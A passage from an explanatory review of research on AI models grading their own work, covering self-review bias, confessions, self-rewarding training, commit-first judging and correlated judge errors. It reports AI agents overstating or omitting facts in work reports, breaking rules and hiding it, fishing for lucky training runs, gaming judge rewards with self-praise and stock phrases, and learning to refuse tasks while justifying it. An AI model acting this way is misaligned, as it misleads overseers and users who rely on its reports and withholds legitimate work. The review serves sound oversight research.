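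Two interventions support the explanation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Tsui also measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two positions. Subtracting that difference while the model processed an error in its own reply made corrections more frequent. This is causal evidence that the position itself makes correction less likely, although it comes from only two small models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89 percent, apparently through a mostly separate mechanism.

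The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but when Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 was allowed on the code-risk task, they saw no consistent change in the bias. They were most likely measuring different things. In Tsui's tests, a reasoning model meets a planted error for the first time while it is still working towards an answer. In the patch tests, it has already reasoned and settled on a patch, so the remaining faults are the ones its reasoning failed to prevent. Where the bias did weaken with longer reasoning, Khullar and colleagues suspect that the exchange had become less on-policy.

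### Why tests on other models' work miss the fault

Developers usually test reviewers on a stored set of examples because it is convenient to give every candidate the same material. Those examples are nearly always someone else's work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format makes no difference. That comparison is harder to interpret because it changes the judge as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many pairings of judge and author, and the inflation was concentrated where the two were the same model.

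Suppose a developer tests a reviewer on other models' patches and finds that broken ones mostly score about 3 out of 10 and working ones about 9. A pass mark of 6 looks safe. In use, the same model reviews patches it has just written, and some of its broken ones now score 7. These patches pass, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the test results.

Off-policy tests sometimes detect a shift in ratings, as they did in the computer-use situations, which were all fixed examples. On ethics essays, which were also fixed, only three of ten models shifted in their own favour, and Gemma 3 27B became 2.4 points more severe. A developer who relied on those essays might have concluded that most models judge themselves harshly.

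### Moving the review to a fresh context

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action, and whatever record of the work the judge needs, into a new conversation. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because their tasks and prompts were simple, they did not test long sessions with many turns, and they had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful of its own accord.

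Direct tests of reviewing in a fresh session give mixed results. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, then had the same model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6 percent, against 21.7 for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1, and that difference is too small to show which is better. The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review too. Song withdrew that claim after discovering that most of the recorded findings from one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Using planted errors may also have made the effect smaller, because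 the model had not written them and self-attribution bias is weaker for work that isn't the model's own.

A larger trial favours separate review more strongly. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting seven coding models to check their work. Some designs sent the agent back to recheck its work when it tried to finish. Others gave the work to a critic that started with a fresh context and could run the software but not change it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, self-checks raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points and critics raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. Critics increased costs by 13 to 25 percent, while self-checks that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish increased them by 60 percent or more. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job done. The critic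 tried a line with the date before the network address and found that the pattern missed it, and the agent then fixed the fault.

However, the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, and none of the seven agents ran on that model. Because the context and the model changed together, the trial can't show how much the fresh context contributed. Hiding the agent's steps from the critic didn't reliably help either. Critics that saw the full record did better on Terminal-Bench, about equally well on SWE-bench and worse on visual tasks. *Adversarial Review* (2026) found no clear gain from a single separate reviewer on a coding benchmark, where 77 percent of solutions passed, about the same as without review.

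A new conversation can help any model only up to a point. Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as somebody else's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent. They may have been unable to catch the rest in any format. A fresh context removes a reason for leniency but doesn't correct a model's mistaken beliefs. GPT-5 scored near-perfectly when judging its own patches in a fresh context, which looks unusual given its leniency towards its own failures on the LiveCodeBench problems.

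### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI has tried the opposite design, in which the model that did the work also reports on it, but the reward for reporting changes. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer, a separate account of their own conduct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes an alternative, the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task.

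Suppose a model knows that its patch to some date-handling code fails in 2100, but the tests include no date that late. If the whole response gets a single grade, admitting the fault could turn a pass into a fail, so training would make admissions rarer. If the patch and the confession are graded separately, the patch earns 1 for passing its tests regardless of what the confession contains, and the confession earns 1 if it mentions the fault and 0 if it conceals it. Admitting the fault therefore raises the total from 1 to 2.

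Encouragingly, the confessions seldom omitted misbehaviour, but the design still has weak points. If the judge grading the confession also misses the fault, a confession that reports no problems earns the full honesty reward. A model with the wrong calendar can also sincerely report that nothing is wrong. *Split Personality Training* adds that honesty training could in theory make the model's ordinary work worse, because it changes the weights used for that work. Its method puts the honest reporter in a small add-on set of weights, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

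Confessions also have the model judge its own conduct from earlier in the same conversation, an arrangement that Khullar and colleagues found risky. The separate reward is meant to train away the model's leniency toward itself, whereas Khullar and colleagues tested ordinary released models.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a related method that needed surprisingly little training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one right and one wrong answer to each of 385 school-level questions, with each answer followed by a truthful reply about whether it was correct. They then gave the model instructions containing an objective to keep secret, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and asked whether it had a hidden objective. Using the model's answers to detect hidden objectives gave an F1 score of 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one and scored 0. The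 rate of false admissions was 1 percent or less.

The training made the model more honest about its conduct, but the model still pursued hidden objectives about as successfully as before. Asking the model whether it had done harm worked less well than asking directly about its objectives. The objective was in the model's instructions, so the model had all the information it needed to answer truthfully. The experiment therefore doesn't apply to faults a model hasn't noticed.

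Asking a model for a self-report without training it to give one looks less promising. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) is a case study of a model that filled in a structured record of its work in the same response as its answer. The record repeated the account in the answer's prose.

### Overstated reports of finished work

In everyday use, agents often overstate what they did when they report on their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within their contexts and describe how they did it. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model, yet the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In their reports on these incomplete reviews, agents claimed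 full coverage 52.8 percent of the time and failed to mention the gap another 27.5 percent of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Coding agents also misreport their work in real projects. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from coding sessions against the records of the work and found that 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session, an agent said its fix ensured that the necessary database tables would exist, but the errors about missing tables came back when the user restarted the server. The agent re-examined its code only after the user objected, and found that the code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. A detector built on GPT-6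 Astra, which reviewed each report in a fresh context against the record of the session, distinguished faithful reports from unfaithful ones with an average F1 of 93 percent.

Models sometimes leave problems they know about out of their reports. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule in an internal document. When told to keep going until the job was done, the agents broke the rule in 43.6 percent of runs. In 87 of 98 violations that the researchers examined closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The final reports often left the violation out.

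Research is a harder case because most readers may see only the write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Their methods were compared with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

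The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated near-identical training runs to get a good score by chance, and the transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Little in the write-ups was strictly false, and Owen and Bye are unsure how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Epoch AI's researchers had to go back through the transcripts and check each result themselves to find these problems.

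## What happens when a model is trained on its own grades?

When a model reviews its own patch too leniently, one faulty patch may reach users. If its verdict also serves as the training reward, the next version of the model will write more patches like that one. This kind of training often improves a model at first. But without known answers to check the grades against, the grades can keep rising after the model's work has stopped improving, or even while it gets worse.

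### One round of the loop

Training a model on its own grades works like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the model scores its own answers. It writes several answers to each question and grades them, and training favours the answers with high grades. The updated model then writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The training step often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other.

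Suppose the model writes four versions of the date patch. One gets 2100 wrong but has a tidy comment explaining the leap-year rule, and the judge gives it the top score. DPO then trains the model to prefer that patch over the lowest scorer, which may be a correct patch with no comments. The model becomes more likely to write tidy comments and to get 2100 wrong. The next round can't correct this, because no step checks the patches against the real calendar.

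### What the early versions kept outside the model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to hostile prompts, each time following one of 16 written principles, and the researchers trained on the rewrites. The resulting model then produced pairs of answers, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one in each pair. A preference model trained on those choices supplied the reward.

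Much of the oversight came from outside the assistant. People wrote the principles and supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The feedback model was typically a separate pretrained model, and the preference model stayed fixed while the assistant trained. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants in conversation found the new ones less harmful than those trained on human harm labels. Even so, too much training produced assistants that answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

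In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the grades it gave its own answers. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO training, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

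After two such rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4 percent of the time, up from 9.9 percent. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent.

This loop also relied on people and other models. It began with 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 grading examples that the researchers kept because they agreed with human rankings. A fixed model wrote the new prompts, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round, and both GPT-4 and the researchers compared the results. The model improved little at mathematics, and its score on one set of school problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Its answers more than doubled in length, which may have biased GPT-4's judgments in the model's favor, although the researchers' blind comparisons agreed with those judgments. Yuan and colleagues ran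 only a few rounds and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why self-rewarding loops can succeed. The reward it analyzes is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to an answer, which is simpler than a written grade. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely.

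For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. At one setting of the training, an ideal round squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent. The top answer's probability rises to 66 percent after one round and 87 percent after two.

The main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which its top answer still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

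(1 / γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of samples per round and T is the number of rounds. c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model assigns to its top answer. The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

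Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, since the second term in the brackets shrinks as T grows. But by definition c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term can't be larger than the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

More importantly, the bound does not depend on which answer is correct. If the answer that starts at 50 percent wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, two rounds leave the model 87 percent sure of it. Sharpening helps when a model's most likely answer is right more often than its average sample, which is often the case. A model whose samples are right 45 percent of the time, but whose top answers are right 60 percent of the time, could gain up to 15 percentage points of accuracy, after which sharpening could only raise its confidence.

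*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. It reports early success followed by collapse, which small training sets prevented. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the updates, but a tendency common to all of them, such as leaning towards a particular answer, keeps growing at the same rate. Under some conditions, learning that carries over between problems offsets this.

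### When the pass rate rises and accuracy does not

Detecting this kind of failure requires an answer key that the training loop never uses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment built around such a key. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times each and judged its own answers without a reference. DPO then trained the model to favour an accepted answer over a rejected one.

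The answer key covered 1,319 other questions. Neither the writer nor the judge had access to it, and it had no effect on the reward. Zhou also deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a short fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off.

Before training, the judge accepted 72 percent of the answers and 21 percent were right. After training, it accepted 94 percent and 20 percent were right.

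The judge had changed along with the writer, so it might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained judge grade the new wrong answers. That judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a 128-question sample, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were tidy and well structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were also shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the result.

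In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct number and kept the rest of the training the same. The judge's pass rate no longer diverged from actual accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The self-assigned reward therefore caused the inflation. The small gain suggests that this set-up left the model little to learn, so Zhou's result is better evidence of what happens to the grades than of how much a model can learn from them.

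### Where the gap comes from

The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is the judge–truth gap. Call the pass rate p and the accuracy EM, for "exact match". The judge accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and wrong ones at the false-positive rate, FPR. Together these make up the pass rate:

p = EM·(1 − FNR) + (1 − EM)·FPR.

Subtracting EM from both sides gives

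p − EM = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR.

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Zhou's figures for one of the three training runs show how they combine. Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the false-negative rate 0.036:

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507.

This matches the difference between the pass rate of 0.716 and the accuracy of 0.209. After training, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the false-negative rate 0.035. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the gap is

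0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.723 − 0.007 = 0.716.

The average over all three runs was slightly higher, at 0.735. Per 1,000 answers, the judge in this run went from accepting about 515 wrong ones to about 723, while the number of right ones it accepted barely changed. Training reduced J, which measures how strongly a reward pushes a model towards correct answers, from 0.31 to 0.06.

A false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − EM. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can be overrated by at most 10 percentage points, however bad the judge is. Zhou's results in the other settings fit this limit.

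| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 4B model, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| School maths, 8B model, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| School maths variants, 4B model, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

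With reasoning on, the gap was small because the model gave fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted more than half of them. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, and the same judge could do much worse on harder questions.

The evidence has clear limits. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and most of the training runs used school maths with reasoning switched off. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the failure appeared in only three of five runs. Still, low accuracy is normal for any model on problems at the edge of its ability, and developers have good reason to train on such problems.

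### Why more judges did not help

Zhou also showed the wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. These judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written after training than of those written before it, which suggests that the answers did not only exploit a quirk of one model. The share accepted rose from 48 to 57 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, from 76 to 92 percent for Gemma 3 12B, and from 57 to 77 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B.

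Zhou then combined the original Qwen judge with Llama and Gemma in the strictest possible panel, which accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent. This was the mildest of the three runs, which averaged 65 percent.

Panels of judges work best when their members err independently, but judges without a reference answer all respond partly to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers are clumsy and each judge accepts 10 percent of them, while the other half are convincing and each judge accepts 90 percent. Each judge then accepts 50 percent of wrong answers overall. If three judges erred independently, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³). Because they all tend to accept the convincing answers, the rate is instead 36.5 percent, the average of 0.1³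 and 0.9³. If training then replaces the clumsy answers with convincing ones, all three judges accept a wrong answer about 73 percent of the time.

A different voting rule doesn't solve this. Zhou proves that under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, more plausible wrong answers are at least as likely to pass as less plausible ones. Such rules include unanimity, majority votes and averages with a pass mark.

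In the measured run, the judges unanimously accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have unanimously accepted 47 percent. Shared mistakes account for the difference, but most of the failure came from training, which had raised every judge's error rate at once.

Training with the panel itself as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Accuracy did not change. Panels can be useful for grading work that has not been optimised for their grades, but that gives little assurance that they will work well as a reward.

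### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the candidate answer, and to reject the answer when unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou then tried commit-first judging, in which the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent on the same 128-question sample, even though the judge could still see the candidate answer.

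The reason is that a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the candidate can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on those problems).

Qwen3-4B solved these problems 93 percent of the time on its own, so the limit was 7 percent. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem rarely match. By the same reasoning, a rate of 71.9 percent means that the answer shown to the judge with the first instruction was influencing its work, so the judge was not solving the problems independently.

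Some of the improvement may also come from giving the judge more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write only about 256 word fragments, while the judge that solved problems unaided in the Gemma runs had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048. Another possible factor is that commit-first judging replaces a score with a simple match, which leaves the judge less to decide.

Grading against a separate solution remained reliable when the grades were used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

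Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the idea on programming with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and the two highest-scoring programs in each batch became the starting point for the next. This process selects programs without changing the model's weights, but it puts pressure on the judge similar to that from training. Half of each program's score came from the judge's grade and half from tests whose results were available during the search. Hidden tests measured whether the programs really worked.

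One task was to merge overlapping intervals. The search settled on a program that also merged intervals that don't touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did and gave that as a reason for full marks. Across two runs, 90 and 93 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, compared with none in either run with commit-first judging.

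On a second task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of high-scoring but faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. Commit-first judging helps a judge that can find the right answer itself but is misled by the one it is grading. If the judge shares the author's mistake, committing first doesn't help and may even cause it to reject correct work. Zhou saw the same effect in code selection, where committing first helped a judge with 8 billion weights and slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion.

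Gozel suggests doing a quick check before using the method, by having the judge solve the tasks and running its solutions against tests it hasn't seen. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty programs of 96. The check is sensible, but with a success rate of one in three, Opus could easily have committed to a wrong solution on the interval task.

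Commit-first judging is still rare. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 settings where the method could apply used it, and nine had the weaker instruction to solve the problem with the candidate answer already in view.

### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, gained far more from self-grading than Zhou did, at least for a while. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on the same kind of school maths. After each solution, the model answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

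Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the true answers. The result probably differs from Zhou's partly because this model could write out its working and, being newly pretrained, had plenty of unused ability for training to bring out.

When the researchers continued training, the reward kept climbing but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the rewards from four judge models from different developers made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed in the same way.

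Rentschler and Roberts prevented this by putting the correct answer into the judge's instructions for a small fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout when they supplied answers for 10 percent of the problems, and slipped only slightly with 1 percent.

The logarithm may partly explain why so few known answers were enough. The reward is −0.01 when the judge is 99 percent sure of "Yes", but it might fall to −6.9 when the judge can tell that the answer is wrong and puts "Yes" at 0.1 percent. A trick that earns a little on most problems can therefore lose a great deal on a few. If this explanation is right, a reward that is only ever 0 or 1 might need a larger share of known answers. Rentschler and Roberts tested only one small model on one kind of problem, so neither percentage is a safe general rule.

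Larger projects have used the same principle. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. A judge model scored the predictions, and the model being trained learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had completed with every field filled in correctly. The team combined the judge's scores with automatic right-or-wrong checks, in a ratio of nine to one. It also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match. The team says the automatic checks provided a stable anchor, but it used several remedies at once, so it is hard to tell how much the checks contributed.

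### What has to stay outside the loop

A stronger judge model is not enough of an outside check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open-ended tasks with rewards from judge models, and evaluated them with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored answers immediately, the rewards rose but the larger model's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model's scores rose too. But the trained models had learned to decline the task and say the refusal was justified, and gpt-oss-120b rated these answers highly. So did GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On a creative-writing benchmark, it preferred the answers of a model built on Llama 3.1 8B to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

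The loop therefore needs some ground truth, both for training and for evaluation. Some known answers or executable tests should feed into the reward, so that convincing errors lower it. Others should have no influence on training or on the choice between versions of the model, because a search can produce faulty answers that pass every test it uses. All of Gozel's faulty interval programs passed the visible tests, none of which included two intervals that were close but didn't touch.

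Developers also have to use this second set, the hidden questions with known answers, to decide when to stop training. In the failures recorded by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts, the model gave itself its highest grades when its answers were no better or much worse. Stopping early can avoid a collapse, but developers need known answers to tell when to stop. If they repeatedly use the same hidden questions to pick the stopping point, those questions gradually become part of the selection, and the developers need new ones.

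This is easiest in maths and programming, because a story or a research report may have no correct answer to hide. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that in story writing, models trained directly on their own verification signal began to insert stray symbols and fragments of other languages into their prose. A human reader notices this at once, so the outside check for such work may have to be people reading a sample of the results, as crowdworkers did for Constitutional AI. People are slower and less exact than an answer key, and they can also be misled by a convincing error.

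## Is a different AI model an independent judge?

The simplest way to stop a model from grading itself is to give the job to another company's model, and this usually helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open-weight models check solutions to problems from nine collections. The solutions came from the checker itself, from others in its family (related models, usually of different sizes) and from models in other families.

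They measured how much more often accepted answers are right than answers in general. In the earlier example, 60 percent of all the patches worked, but 84 percent of those the judge accepted did, a gain of 24 points. In the study, gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked other families. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly fewer from other families. (Strong models may also gain little from checking themselves because they already do it while they work. The Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their solutions.)

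But even across model families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models from different makers can resemble each other because they learned from the same teacher model or trained on the same text.

### Different makers, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two of the actual models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions had more options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

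Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. In one case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

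Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Whatever its cause, the agreement can distort a judge's grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, in some cases especially those from the judge's own company. The grades also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake.

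*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping web data and similar training as possible causes. These figures probably exaggerate the models' similarity. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50 percent chance will miss by the same amount in the same direction because neither knows the outcome.

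### Learning from the judge's own writing

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If that other model or a related one is also the judge, the new model may pick up habits that the judge rates highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting inflation of scores "preference leakage" in their paper of that name.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small pretrained model on each set of answers. These copies are the "students". The three teachers then judged the students against each other. For each student, the preference leakage score compares the share of wins its own teacher gives it with the average of what the two teachers give it:

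score = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) ÷ average win rate.

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40 percent when Gemini is. The average is 50 percent, and the first rate is 10 points above it, so the student's score is 10/50, or 20 percent. The reported figure is the mean of the two students' scores.

The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

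| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The 19.3 percent figure matters most for anyone choosing a judge by name. The training data in that test came from a Mistral model that had learned from the answers of GPT-4o or Gemini, a connection you can't see from its name. With a fresh set of prompts, the score was 22.3 percent. The drop to 2.8 percent is harder to interpret because the judges in that test were also older and probably weaker, and a judge that chooses more randomly shows less preference of any kind.

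All four figures come from one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, and one student model, Mistral 7B. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when teacher and judge were the same. This doesn't prove that those two judges were impartial, because two judges with identical tastes would give a student the same share of wins and also score zero.

Hiding names would not prevent the problem. The judges did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. Yet a small trained classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers contained detectable traces of their teachers. Part of the leakage came from style, since having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite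 answers, such as maths. It rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Higher scores for similar models

Since names and published training details are unreliable guides, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' answers. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

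CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over many questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 five-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64 and they would share a wrong answer on about 1, so they would agree on about 65. If they actually agree on 79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

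Nine judges then graded free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. This is partly because better models are also more similar to good judges. With the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51 percent correct compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

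Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes would produce the same pattern even without the favouritism the name implies.

The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and its cause remains unclear. If the trend continues, developers will have fewer independent judges to choose from just as people become less able to check the models' work themselves.

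### Measuring family bias

Family bias is a judge model's tendency to overrate the outputs of related models. As with self-preference, real differences in quality can distort measurements of this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the measurement error can be and how to correct it.

The experiment used four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers. The obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the other three. The corrected measure is how much more support a given family gets from its own judge than from the other judges.

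| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 6 points | 8 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 0 points | 8 points |

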